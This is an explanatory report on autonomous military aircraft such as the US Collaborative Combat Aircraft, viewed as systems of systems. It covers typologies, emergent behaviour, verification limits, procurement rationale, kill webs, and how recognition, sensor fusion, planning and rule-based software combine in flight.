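# Autonomous military aircraft as parts of complex adaptive systems of systems: how they are joined and whether they can be verified

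## What makes a group of military systems complex and adaptive

An autonomous military aircraft has software that can fly it and choose at least some of its tasks without a person at the controls. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets of this kind, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly with crewed fighters. The first two prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. Because these jets depend on data and orders from elsewhere, engineers describe them as members of a "system of systems", and some add that the whole is "complex" and "adaptive". The choice of words affects what anyone can check about the whole before relying on it.

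Take a small example. A crewed fighter flies with two uncrewed jets. A radar on the ground, far behind them, watches the same airspace, and a command post assigns work. The radar detects an unknown aircraft at long range. One of the uncrewed jets, well ahead of the fighter, detects it too, from another angle and with another sensor. Software combines the two reports, a step called sensor fusion, into a track: a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. All five members now see that track on one shared picture. The command post asks the fighter's pilot to investigate, and the pilot sends the second uncrewed jet. (Cost and risk to pilots are the usual reasons for splitting the job up.)

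### Maier's five marks

A system of systems is a set of systems, each with its own use and management, joined to do what none could do alone. Each member is called a constituent system. The literal meaning of the phrase is much broader and would include a personal computer, because its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gives this example and proposes a stricter test.

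A system of systems is usually identified by five characteristics, all from Maier. Operational independence means that a member can still do something useful without the others. Managerial independence means that separate owners buy and run the members, at least partly for their own purposes. Geographic distribution means that the members are far enough apart that they can exchange information but not mass or energy (Smith, Harikumar and Ruth, 2011, *An Army-Centric System of Systems Analysis (SoSA) Definition*). Emergent behaviour is behaviour that the whole system shows but no single member does. Evolutionary development means that the system is never finished, because members join, leave and change.

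For Maier, only the two kinds of independence determine whether a group is a system of systems. The other three characteristics are typical, and SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the systems engineering profession's online reference work, accordingly lists all five as characteristics rather than criteria. An air-defence system on a single warship can therefore qualify, while one spread over hundreds of square miles may not if a single authority buys it, runs it and removes whatever would let its parts work separately.

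The ground radar in the example easily passes Maier's test, but the uncrewed jets are harder to classify. If a jet can fly a useful reconnaissance sortie with no fighter nearby, it has operational independence. If it can do nothing useful without the fighter, Maier's test treats it as a remote part of the fighter, however far ahead it flies. It could still qualify under Jamshidi's rule, which requires only a majority of the five marks and which slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) contrast with Maier's.

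Maier's rule is more useful here because it predicts trouble. According to Maier, projects that meet only one of the two conditions tend to struggle, as the International Space Station did. Separate national agencies built its parts, but the parts could do little alone, and the station could not stay in orbit without one particular Russian component. An uncrewed jet with its own programme office but no use apart from the fighter would also meet only one condition. The remedy is redundancy, which costs money. Maier's air-defence network, for example, has fallback modes down to a gunner with binoculars.

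### Who is in charge

The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) sorts systems of systems into four types according to who controls the whole. It takes three of the types from Maier and adds a fourth, "acknowledged".

| Type | Control of the whole | What the example would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager builds and runs it for a set purpose. Members can work alone but normally serve the whole. | One office buys the fighter, jets, radar and command post, and decides every upgrade. |
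| Acknowledged | The whole has a manager, goals and money. Each member keeps its own owner, goals and money too. | An office for the shared picture asks the separate programme offices to make changes. |
| Collaborative | Members cooperate more or less voluntarily towards an agreed purpose. | An ally's radar joins by agreement, and can leave. |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose. | Members find each other's data on a common network and start using it. |

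The example would probably be an acknowledged system of systems. Most of the programmes that the Department of Defense studied for the guide were of this type, because American defence money and authority are mostly assigned to individual platforms. According to SEBoK, real cases also mix types and change from one to another over time. An ally's radar, for instance, could make part of the example collaborative while the rest stayed acknowledged.

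Maier warned that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will assume cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably happen. For example, the radar's owners might change how often it sends reports, for good reasons of their own. If nobody has the authority to stop them, the fusion software in the jets has to handle the new reporting rate.

The four labels have critics. In *Driving SoS Engineering*, Pratt (2026), of Australia's defence science organisation, found many typologies but none that specifically directs the engineering of such systems. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* describes the 2008 guide as largely out of step with later research, and work on a revision began in 2025. The types are still a good guide to who can give an order, but they don't specify what to build.

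Maier advised designers to concentrate on the interfaces, because when the member systems are independent, the designer of the whole controls only the message standards between them. Military systems have also relied on people to hold them together. Maier counted the shared assumptions that operators learn in training, including boot camp, as part of an air-defence network's architecture. An uncrewed jet doesn't go through that training, so somebody has to write whatever a human wingman would have taken for granted about the other members into its software or into the messages it receives.

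### Emergent behaviour

Some emergent behaviour is the reason for joining the systems. An air-defence network can use its radars selectively so that an attacker has trouble targeting any one of them, a property that no single radar has. Other emergent behaviour is unwanted. If the ground radar and the forward jet disagree slightly about where the unknown aircraft is, the fusion software may record two aircraft, and the command post may send an uncrewed jet after each. One jet would then be chasing an aircraft that doesn't exist, even though every member could have met its own specification.

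The Department of Defense's working definition is narrower and covers behaviour that is unexpected or cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts. The guide counts behaviour as unpredictable even when the only obstacle is the time and money needed to trace every logical path through the combined functions and data. Five members with ten operating modes each have 100,000 possible combinations of modes, not counting differences in the weather, the timing of messages or the enemy. An engineer with the recordings could probably explain the double track afterwards, but nobody had examined that combination beforehand.

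The Internet is a documented case of the harmful kind. Maier reported that routing protocols based on local decisions, like the Internet's, are very prone to collective failures, even though local decisions ought to make a network robust, and that engineers had to choose parameters carefully to keep the network from collapsing. One reason for this weakness was that the designers assumed no node would be malicious. That assumption is worse for a military network, because its opponents have a strong reason to feed it false data.

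### How "complex adaptive" entered defence thinking

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to their surroundings. Ant colonies and markets are common examples. American defence engineers took up the idea in the early 2000s. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on national security, dates its investigation to 2003, and this later grew into an initiative on "complex adaptive systems of systems". Around the same time, Norman and Kuras of the MITRE Corporation argued in *Engineering Complex Systems* that the Air and Space Operations Center, from which the Air Force commands air operations, was best thought of as a complex system.

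*Complex Adaptive Systems and the Development of Force Structures* (Murphy, 2014), an Air University thesis by an officer with a doctorate in mathematics, is the fullest Air Force treatment of the subject. Murphy defined a complex adaptive system by seven features. Its parts are diverse, interdependent and adaptive, and they interact nonlinearly, meaning that effects need not be proportional to causes. The whole shows emergence, coevolution (each side's changes prompt changes in the other) and path dependence (history constrains what can happen next). Murphy argued that the Air Force's force structure, roughly the mix of equipment it owns, has all seven features, and that the service's analysts wrongly treated it as linear.

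The fleet in Murphy's study adapts through planning and purchases, which is very different from five machines adjusting to each other in the air. Bonnie Johnson's *A Framework for Engineered Complex Adaptive Systems of Systems* (2019) comes closer to describing that kind of adjustment. According to the summary on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Dissertations* page, Johnson's design calls for intelligent members that can predict the effects of their own actions. But it is a theory of a system to be built, and gives no evidence that existing formations behave that way.

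### Where adaptation can happen

In the example, adaptation could happen in three ways. A model on board could learn in flight, with its weights (the numbers set during training) changing as data arrive. The network could reassign tasks in flight, as when one jet loses its sensor and the other takes over the search. People could also change the software or tactics between missions, after studying the last one.

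In-flight learning, which the word "adaptive" tends to suggest, should be assumed only if a combat aircraft's makers have documented it. A neural network whose weights are fixed before take-off does not learn in the air. It may respond sensibly to a situation its designers never listed, and if it has memory, its outputs also depend on earlier inputs, but the rule connecting inputs to outputs does not change during the flight. If the weights did change, the network in combat would no longer be the one the testers had examined.

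Collaborative Combat Aircraft are partly intended to be reassigned in flight. Their mission autonomy, the software that interprets the situation and chooses tactics and tasks within limits set by humans, is meant to do this, although a pilot or command post can also reassign the aircraft manually. Flight tests are needed to determine how well the software does it. Revision between missions is the safest of the three to assume, because engineers update software and crews change tactics, so the organisation operating an aircraft learns even if the aircraft's neural network is completely frozen.

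Outside evidence on what military aircraft actually do is limited and getting old. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), Byrnes and Olson, both majors in an Air Force flight test squadron, judged that contractors' work on advanced aircraft resembled the robotics of the 1970s, with better sensors, more processing power, and tasks broken into well-defined phases, and that machine learning was used piecemeal. They wrote before either CCA prototype had flown, so their judgement cannot establish what those aircraft do now.

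Byrnes and Olson also distinguished "direct function" from "emergent function" weapons. In a direct function weapon, designers put the governing logic into the device. An emergent function weapon works only through the interaction of many devices, none of which is programmed with the overall task. They illustrated the difference with ants in a terrarium, where four wander about but 40 or 400 begin to organise themselves. Two uncrewed jets that each carry their own mission software belong in the direct function category. They may well produce emergent behaviour, but they do not need it to function.

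### Whether the label is too loose

Sceptics fairly complain that "complex adaptive" covers so much that applying it to a fighter formation tells an engineer very little. Glass (2009), in *Complex Adaptive Systems of Systems (CASoS) Engineering*, applied the full phrase "complex adaptive systems of systems" to tropical rain forests, cities, governments and health care. The definitions also disagree. Selzer (2024), in *Taking Cues From Complexity*, required that a complex adaptive system have no centralised control, which would seem to exclude any formation that takes its orders from a command post.

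In *A Case for Sandia Investment in Complex Adaptive Systems Science and Technology*, Johnson, Backus and colleagues at Sandia (2012) acknowledged that there was no universally accepted definition of a complex adaptive system. They offered a stricter one: a system whose structure changes to enable success in its environment. A system that only varies with its environment, as a thermostat does, does not qualify. A formation that picks from a fixed set of responses therefore seems to fall short, while one that reassigns roles among its members has a better claim. The clearest case is the formation together with the engineers and crews who revise it, since Johnson and colleagues allowed adaptation by deliberate design.

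Once the label is precise, it yields claims that a trial could refute:

- Interaction: results for each member alone will not predict results for the five together. Testers can write the prediction down before a joint trial. If it holds, "complex" has added nothing.
- Learning: the same recorded inputs will produce different outputs before and after a sortie. If engineers reset the software's memory, replay the recording and get identical outputs, nothing on board has learned.
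- Nonlinearity: a small change can have a large effect. Engineers can delay the radar's messages in small steps and see whether the shared picture degrades gradually or breaks at some point.
- Coevolution: performance will fall as an opponent adjusts. A team playing the enemy can rehearse this, though a real enemy may adjust differently.

### Verification, validation and reliability

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. For example, if the specification requires every track to reach the fighter within two seconds, testers can time the messages to check whether the system meets this requirement.

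Validation is checking that the specification fits the real task. A system that meets a two-second limit in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if two seconds is too slow for a pilot in an actual interception.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job under stated conditions for a stated period. A figure measured in clear weather with no jamming is weak evidence of reliability in contested airspace, and the members' separate figures alone do not give the reliability of the whole group.

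A system of systems may lack a specification to test against. The Department of Defense found that the goal for the whole is often an improved capability, without a well-specified technical measure. A verifier cannot time or count "a better shared picture", for example. SEBoK also lists obstacles to testing the whole: there may be no money or authority for it, the members change on different schedules, and repeating an end-to-end test after every change can cost too much. It says that often the only good measure of performance comes from actual operations, or else from estimates based on modelling, simulation and analysis. Combat aircraft face the full range of actual operations only in wartime. Estimates depend on a valid model, and the Department of Defense warned that validity is particularly hard to establish for systems of this kind.

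## Why air forces divide one aircraft's work among many

Air forces know much better how to test a single fighter, with its own radar, weapons and pilot, than a group of aircraft that depend on each other. They explain why they are building such groups anyway in doctrine, research programmes, budget requests and contract announcements. These documents are good evidence of what an air force wants, how it reasons and how much money it has put in, but weak evidence that anything works. For example, the U.S. Air Force claims in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that two new uncrewed jets "meet rigorous mission requirements", but this is the buyer's own judgement, and the press release includes no test results.

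### Cost, delay and countermeasures

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, set out much of the American case for dividing the work in 2015, when it began a programme called System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE). The United States had long relied on a fairly small number of very capable aircraft that each did many jobs. According to DARPA's *Operating in Contested Environments* (2015), such aircraft were often too expensive to buy in the quantities needed, and could take so long to develop that their electronics were obsolete before they entered service. Rival countries could get much of the same technology on commercial markets. DARPA's programme summary, *SoSITE*, adds that these rivals sometimes completed several upgrades while the United States was still developing and buying one weapon system.

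Much of the expense comes from keeping the pilot alive. *System of System Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE)* (Shaw, 2016), a set of slides by the programme's manager, calls survivability "THE dominant cost driver" for crewed combat aircraft. The slides rank survival first and lethality second for crewed aircraft, because a human life and a very expensive airframe are at stake. For an "attritable" uncrewed aircraft, which its owner wants back but can accept losing, lethality comes first and survival second. For an expendable one, lethality still comes first, but low cost is second and survival is not ranked.

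Shaw also blamed survivability for slow upgrades. On a stealthy fighter, for example, a new antenna can change how the whole aircraft reflects radar, so a sensor upgrade becomes a problem for the airframe's designers.

SoSITE proposed spreading the work across several aircraft. One might carry the best sensor, another the weapons, and a third the equipment for jamming enemy radar. Common standards would let engineers swap modules between them, and the fighter would no longer need the newest version of everything. Shaw compared this to installing a new app without buying a new phone. The comparison is slightly loose because most apps have little to do with each other, whereas a new sensor on one jet changes the data that the fusion software on every other aircraft in the group has to work with.

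Shaw also argued that a military system has a short useful life once an opponent discovers how to counter it, and that the countermeasure usually takes less time to develop than the system did. The slides cite night bombing in the Second World War and Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam. If this is right, a changing mix of cheaper aircraft is harder to prepare for than a single excellent one that enemy engineers can study for decades while it stays in service. Shaw therefore wanted commanders to put off choosing which systems to use, and for what, until they needed them. DARPA also hoped that variety would reduce "common-cause vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that disable many aircraft at once because they share the same part or design.

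Recent evidence supports DARPA's diagnosis. In its 2026 review of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Department of Defense still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget. The average time to deliver a capability had grown to over 12 years, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), though the headline mistakes this total for the delay. These findings don't show that dividing the work among many aircraft would solve the problem. SoSITE also aimed to show that countering a mixed force would cost an adversary more than fielding it cost the United States. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its summary gives no figure for either cost.

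### From kill chain to kill web

American doctrine divides an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, fire, and assess the result. Traditionally, one aircraft performed most of the steps itself or worked with partners that planners had assigned beforehand. In a kill web, different members can perform each step, and people or software choose which ones to use during the attack.

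The five-member formation from the previous section illustrates the difference. Suppose that the radar, the fighter and each jet can find and track a target, that either the command post or the pilot can approve an attack, and that the fighter and both jets carry missiles. That gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible routes from detection to attack. If the enemy destroys the radar, 18 remain, whereas a fixed chain from the radar through the command post to the fighter would no longer work.

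DARPA's 2015 announcement does not use the phrase "kill web", but it describes the main elements of one, which are functions spread over many aircraft and parts that engineers can recombine. Shaw's advice to choose roles late is the remaining element. A later DARPA programme, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, used the phrase in its title and worked on helping commanders pick sensors and weapons from different services. The idea also came from the US Navy, which had spent years before SoSITE working on ways for a ship to fire at targets that only another ship or an aircraft could detect.

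The count of 24 assumes that every member can communicate with every other. If jamming cuts all the links, only one route is left, in which the fighter finds the target, the pilot approves the attack and the fighter shoots.

### What the US Air Force has committed to

The U.S. Air Force has ordered aircraft based on these ideas through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), an Air Force official arrived at the programme's best-known figure, 1,000 aircraft, in 2023 by assuming two uncrewed jets for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. The service used the figure to plan bases, training and maintenance. It isn't an estimate of how many jets a particular war would require.

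The main military reason is China, whose long-range missiles and air defences have made it harder for American aircraft to control the air. The Air Force hopes that larger numbers of aircraft could overwhelm those defences. "You can create mass, and so many targets out in the battlespace," General Kenneth Wilsbach said in 2023, as quoted in an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service paper. Wilsbach then commanded the Pacific Air Forces and is now the Air Force's chief of staff. The service also plans to operate from many scattered locations rather than a few large bases, and uncrewed jets there could add sensors and long-range weapons.

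The U.S. Air Force announced the first production awards on 17 June 2026. General Atomics and Anduril, which built the two prototypes, both received contracts. Their aircraft lose the "Y" that marks a prototype and become the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the contracts cover the first three production lots and that the official in charge would not disclose how the companies will share them. The price is also secret, but the official said it met or beat the goal of a third of an F-35 fighter's price, or roughly $30 million.

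In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink went further and announced that the Air Force intended to have at least 500 of these jets in service by 2032. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) also reported a separate plan for 500 Massed Modular Aircraft by the same year, which are cheaper drones intended to eventually replace the MQ-9 Reaper.

| Stated quantity | Date | How firm it is |
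|---|---|---|
| More than 150 CCA | End of the decade | Production contracts for the first three lots; the Air Force will order more later |
| At least 500 CCA | 2032 | The Air Force Secretary's stated intention |
| About 1,000 CCA | None given | A long-term aim that began as a planning assumption |

If the Air Force has only a little over 150 jets at the end of the decade, it will need about 350 more in the following two years or so, a far faster rate than it has contracted for. It asked Congress for $996.5 million in 2027 to begin buying the jets.

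The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software under separate contracts. It put six companies in a pool and funded three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month competitive phases. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft. Any of the six may sell software for either jet if the software complies with a government-owned interface standard. This lets the Air Force change suppliers without changing aircraft. But six suppliers and two aircraft make twelve possible pairings, and a good test result for one pairing does not automatically carry over to the other eleven.

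Both aircraft have now been through live-fire tests, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that a validation event would follow in December.

### Europe's fighter and its network

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was to combine a crewed fighter, uncrewed "remote carriers" and a network connecting them, called the "combat cloud". The fighter was meant to replace France's Rafales and the German and Spanish Eurofighters.

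On 8 June 2026 France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) attributed the decision to disagreements between Dassault Aviation, the French manufacturer, and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. Dassault's head had not wanted the project to be "co-managed". A German official told AFP that the "actual core" of FCAS, which the official described as a nervous system for aircraft and drones, would continue.

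The official was speaking on the day of an embarrassing cancellation and had every reason to stress what was left, so the remark is weak evidence that the network had always mattered more than the aircraft. Funding is also uncertain. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reported that the existing FCAS contracts end this year. The network may now have to connect rival fighters. Airbus and seven other companies have formed an alliance to build a new fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*, while Dassault has insisted that it could build one alone.

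Maier's distinction between directed and collaborative systems, described in the previous section, fits this history fairly well. A joint fighter needs someone with the authority to settle its design, and the partners could not agree on who that should be. A network needs less, mainly agreement on messages and on who may see which data, which is probably why it was easier to save. The partners will still have to keep to that agreement as each upgrades its own aircraft.

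### China's doctrine of systems confrontation

Chinese military doctrine also treats modern war as a confrontation between opposing systems of systems, an idea older than SoSITE. In this view, a side can win by paralysing its enemy's system, without destroying most of the aircraft in it. It does so by attacking the flow of information, command posts and whatever else holds the parts together. Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the doctrine in detail in 2018 under the name "system destruction warfare".

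SoSITE's designers wanted to spread an aircraft's functions out so that no single loss would be fatal, but under Chinese doctrine, commanders are to look for the links and nodes that a spread-out force cannot do without. A kill web with 24 routes can survive the loss of a radar, but is fragile against anything that stops its members from communicating. Published doctrine is evidence only of what Chinese planners would try to do. Whether they could disrupt a particular American data link is a technical question.

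### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to putting the sensor on one aircraft and the weapon on another is that an enemy can jam the radio link between them, which replaces a cable inside a single fighter. The usual reply is onboard autonomy. A jet that can interpret its own sensor data and continue with its last orders can still act if the link breaks. DARPA made autonomy under human management one of SoSITE's objectives, and the Air Force intends its new jets to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction from a pilot.

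The reply is convincing for flying and searching, but less so for attack. If a jet needs a person's approval to fire, jamming can still prevent the shot. If it may fire without approval once the link fails, an enemy could remove human control by jamming the link. Commanders could approve targets or areas before take-off, but the situation may change after the link is lost. An isolated jet also loses the second view of the target that made the shared track better than its own. So autonomy replaces some of what the network provided, and the more it replaces, the more the jet relies on mission software that somebody has to verify.

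Dividing the work among many aircraft also adds the task of making them fit together. Shaw complained that open standards require everyone to agree on message formats, which takes time and keeps new technology out, so SoSITE developed software to translate between different formats. The Air Force has taken nearly the opposite approach with its new jets, requiring every autonomy supplier to follow one government-owned standard. That should make suppliers easier to replace, but it doesn't deal with the older aircraft in the formation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on how the F-35 will fit in.

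At $30 million each, 1,000 jets would cost about $30 billion. The Air Force describes them as an addition to its crewed fighters, not a replacement, so they save money only compared with buying enough extra fighters to do the same work. The savings also depend heavily on buying in bulk, because that spreads the development costs over more aircraft. In its 2025 budget documents, the Air Force projected spending about $8.9 billion on research and development for these jets from 2025 to 2029. Spread over the first 150 aircraft, that would be about $59 million each, or twice the purchase price. Over 1,000 aircraft, it would be about $9 million each. The first figure overstates the development cost of the early jets, because some of the money is for later versions.

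They also depend on the jets staying cheap enough to lose. The January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper noted that the second version might be more complicated and include stealth technology, which would bring back the expense that SoSITE was meant to avoid. Even at $30 million, a jet costs several times as much as a typical long-range air-defence missile, so an enemy that can shoot each one down with one or two missiles spends less than the Air Force loses. To justify their cost, the jets would need to survive fairly often, use up a lot of enemy missiles, or achieve enough before they are lost.

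Officials expect further savings from training. Crews could practise with simulated jets, so the real ones would fly less and need less maintenance. This may well save money, but it would also leave fewer chances to discover how the jets behave alongside real crews in real weather.

The last objection is that this planning gives too little attention to how the aircraft will cooperate. The House Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on the jets' missions and on the controls pilots will use to direct them, and the Congressional Research Service listed the jets' ability to work with other combat aircraft as a possible subject for oversight. The Air Force can fairly reply that it has a squadron in Nevada, the Experimental Operations Unit, working out how to use the jets, and that it will pay the full software licence fee only if a supplier's product meets the needs of the people operating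 it. Both are sensible ways to learn about teamwork, but the Air Force's 2026 announcements set targets for quantity, price and delivery date, not for how much better a fighter should perform with two of these jets than without them.

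## How perception, planning, rules and shared data work together in flight

Two uncrewed jets can help a fighter only if software on several aircraft does its part of each job and passes on the result in time. The companies that write this software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft keep most details of how it works private. But Lockheed Martin engineers have published a fairly detailed account of how the F-35 builds its picture of the sky, the Air Force describes the standards that connect its new jets to their software, and textbooks cover the general methods of recognition and planning. These sources are enough to follow one task through the five-member formation described earlier.

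### One task, from detection to assessment

The ground radar detects an unknown aircraft. The fighter's pilot must identify it and, if it is an enemy, decide whether to attack. The table shows an illustrative version of the task in which only the pilot can approve an attack.

| Step | Input | Software that acts | Output | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar echoes, heat, radio signals | Signal processing in each sensor | Reports of where something was, and when | The pilot, by switching a sensor off |
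| Recognise | Features of those signals | Recogniser | A label with a score | A threshold that leaves weak scores as "unknown" |
| Fuse | Reports from every member | Fusion engine | A track with an identity and error estimates | An operator who corrects or drops the track |
| Plan | Tracks, fuel, orders, limits | Planner in the mission autonomy | A proposed task for each jet | The pilot, or a rule that excludes the task |
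| Fly | The chosen task and route | Flight autonomy | Commands to the engine and control surfaces | Built-in flight limits, or the pilot recalling the jet |
| Approve | The track and the rules of engagement | Rule checker | "Conditions met" or "not met" | The pilot, by withholding approval |
| Engage | An approved target and its track | Fire control | A missile launch | The pilot, until launch |
| Assess | New sensor reports | Fusion engine | An estimate of whether the target is still flying | The pilot, who decides whether to continue |

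Most of these steps run at the same time, and a new sensor report can cancel a plan that is already under way. Errors in the earlier steps of the table can also carry into the later ones. By the time the pilot approves an attack, several programs have affected what the display shows, and the pilot usually has no independent view of an aircraft 60 km away.

A trial can test some rows and skip others. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A's first missile shot from its internal weapons bay was at a digital target. Its sensors therefore had no real aircraft to find.

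### How a recogniser arrives at a label

A learned recogniser is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, such as infrared images of known aircraft types. In flight it receives each new reading as a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and produces one raw score for each aircraft type in its training data. A standard formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

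If the raw scores are 2.0 for a fighter, 1.0 for an airliner and 0.1 for a drone, the shares are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the recogniser outputs "fighter, 0.66".

A score of 0.66 for "fighter" can be read as a 66% chance that the aircraft is a fighter only if engineers have checked, on similar cases, that labels with that score are right about 66% of the time. The scores for all the labels add up to 1 whatever the sensor is pointing at. If it is pointing at a weather balloon, the network still divides the total among fighter, airliner and drone, and may give nearly all of it to one of them. A threshold for "unknown" catches the balloon only if every score falls below it.

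Much of a fighter's recognition involves no learning in this sense. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes an electronic warfare system that picks up radio emissions and compares them with a file of known emitters, which specialists compile from intelligence before the mission. The F-35 also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one aircraft sends a radio question and a friendly one sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the other aircraft may be a civilian one without the military codes or an ally with a broken transponder.

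Aircraft are beginning to use learned models alongside these older methods. Trimble reported in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* that an AI model on an F-35 solved a confusing identification problem in real time during a company flight demonstration. This is reasonable evidence that such a model can run on board fast enough to be useful, but measuring how often it would be wrong takes many trials.

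### How fusion turns reports into tracks

Each time a report arrives, the F-35's fusion software first determines whether it belongs to an existing track or a new one, a step called data association.

Suppose the ground radar places the unknown aircraft 60.0 km from the fighter, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.4 km, and the forward jet places it at 60.5 km, with a typical error of 0.2 km. If both reports describe the same aircraft, the two distances should typically differ by about 0.45 km, the square root of 0.4² + 0.2². They actually differ by 0.5 km, so the software treats them as one object. If they differed by 3 km, it would open a second track.

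The software then combines the two reports. A common method weights each one by 1 divided by the square of its error, which gives 6.25 for the radar and 25 for the jet. The combined estimate is 60.4 km with a typical error of 0.18 km, slightly smaller than the jet's alone.

This works only if the stated errors are right. If the jet's navigation is off by 3 km and nobody knows, the association step will create a double track like the one in the first section. The method also assumes that the reports are independent. Suppose the radar's data has already reached the jet over the data link, and the jet's software has included it in its estimate of 60.4 km. If the fighter's software adds the radar's report again, the stated error falls to 0.16 km without any new evidence.

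F-35s share tracks, error estimates and identification features over a radio link. According to Lemons and colleagues, the amount and detail of this information posed one of the largest challenges in designing the fusion software. The team had to ensure that the displayed tracks were real and not duplicates, and it was still dealing with clutter in the last few software versions of the development phase. The older method of putting the tracks from every sensor and data link on one display was worse. Skaff (2013), also of Lockheed Martin, explained that this clutters the display because each source shows all its tracks at the same time.

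The F-35's software also estimates which side the object is on and what class and type it is, with a confidence level. About once a second, it ranks the tracks and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. If something is missing, it sends a request to a scheduler, which selects a sensor mode to fill the gap and balances that task against the search for new aircraft. Pilots of older fighters spent minutes setting up radar scans by hand.

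The scheduler is a big improvement, but it uses the current picture to set where the sensors look next. If the software wrongly ranks a dangerous aircraft as unimportant, it may collect less of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

A fusion engine that works well on a fighter may not work as well for a whole formation. Mitchell (2024) noted in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that practical engines are tightly tuned to one platform's sensors and computers and to a limited range of tracks. Good reports from an unfamiliar radar could therefore still produce poor tracks on the fighter. Mitchell proposed an architecture for combining several existing engines instead of extending one.

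### How a planner chooses among tasks

Once there is a track, the mission autonomy must choose which aircraft should take a closer look. A simple planner scores each option by multiplying the value of the task by the chance of success, then subtracting the expected losses, the fuel used and a penalty for delay. The numbers below are invented and share one scale. Identifying the unknown aircraft is worth 100 points, and losing a jet counts as a loss of 200.

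| | Forward jet | Rear jet |
|---|---|---|
| Value × chance of success | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.7 = 70 |
| Cost of a jet × chance of losing it | 200 × 0.10 = 20 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 |
| Fuel | 15 | 10 |
| Delay | 5 | 15 |
| Score | 50 | 41 |

The planner sends the forward jet. If the penalty for losing a jet rises to 400 points, the forward jet's score falls to 30 and the rear jet's to 37, so the planner sends the rear jet instead, even though nothing in the sky has changed. Somebody has to choose this penalty, which represents how willing the air force is to lose a jet.

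However valuable the task, a jet must keep enough fuel to get home and stay out of forbidden airspace. Planners usually treat these limits as hard constraints. They discard any option that breaks one, then compare the scores of those that remain.

Assigning tasks to two jets is easy, but there are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten tasks to ten jets, one each. Standard algorithms can find the best assignment quickly if a plan's total score is the sum of the scores for each jet's task. Often it isn't, because a jet that jams a radar changes the risk for every other jet nearby. Planners then have to use shortcuts that find a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. If two plans score 50 and 49, small changes in the tracks could make the jets swap tasks every few seconds, so designers often add a penalty for switching.

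This is a textbook planner, and the ones in Collaborative Combat Aircraft may work quite differently. For example, a neural network trained in simulation can choose an action directly from the situation, without a table of scores that anyone can inspect. The tradeoff between risk and value still exists, but it is spread across the reward used in training and the network's weights.

### Rules written by hand

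An expert system is a program built from if-then rules that engineers write based on human expertise. For example, a rule might end the search and send the aircraft home if its fuel is below the amount needed to return plus a reserve. The program compares its rules with the current facts and applies those that match, which may produce new facts that trigger further rules. Engineers can read the rules and usually trace which ones led to an action.

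DARPA tried this in combat aviation in the 1980s with the Pilot's Associate, a programme to build software that would advise a fighter pilot. Separate expert systems monitored the aircraft's condition, assessed the situation outside, and planned the mission and tactics. Another managed the displays and tried to infer the pilot's intentions so that the advice would fit them. The teams demonstrated the software in simulators. Running that much reasoning in real time on the computers of the day was a serious problem.

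TacAir-Soar, which researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere developed in the 1990s, went further and replaced the pilot, though only in simulation. It had more than 5,000 hand-written rules and flew roughly 700 simulated sorties during a two-day military exercise in 1997. But the simulator supplied much of what the rules needed as ready-made facts, such as the bearing of another aircraft, which a real jet has to obtain through recognition and fusion. Rules also cover only the situations their writers thought of, and it is hard to foresee how thousands of them will interact.

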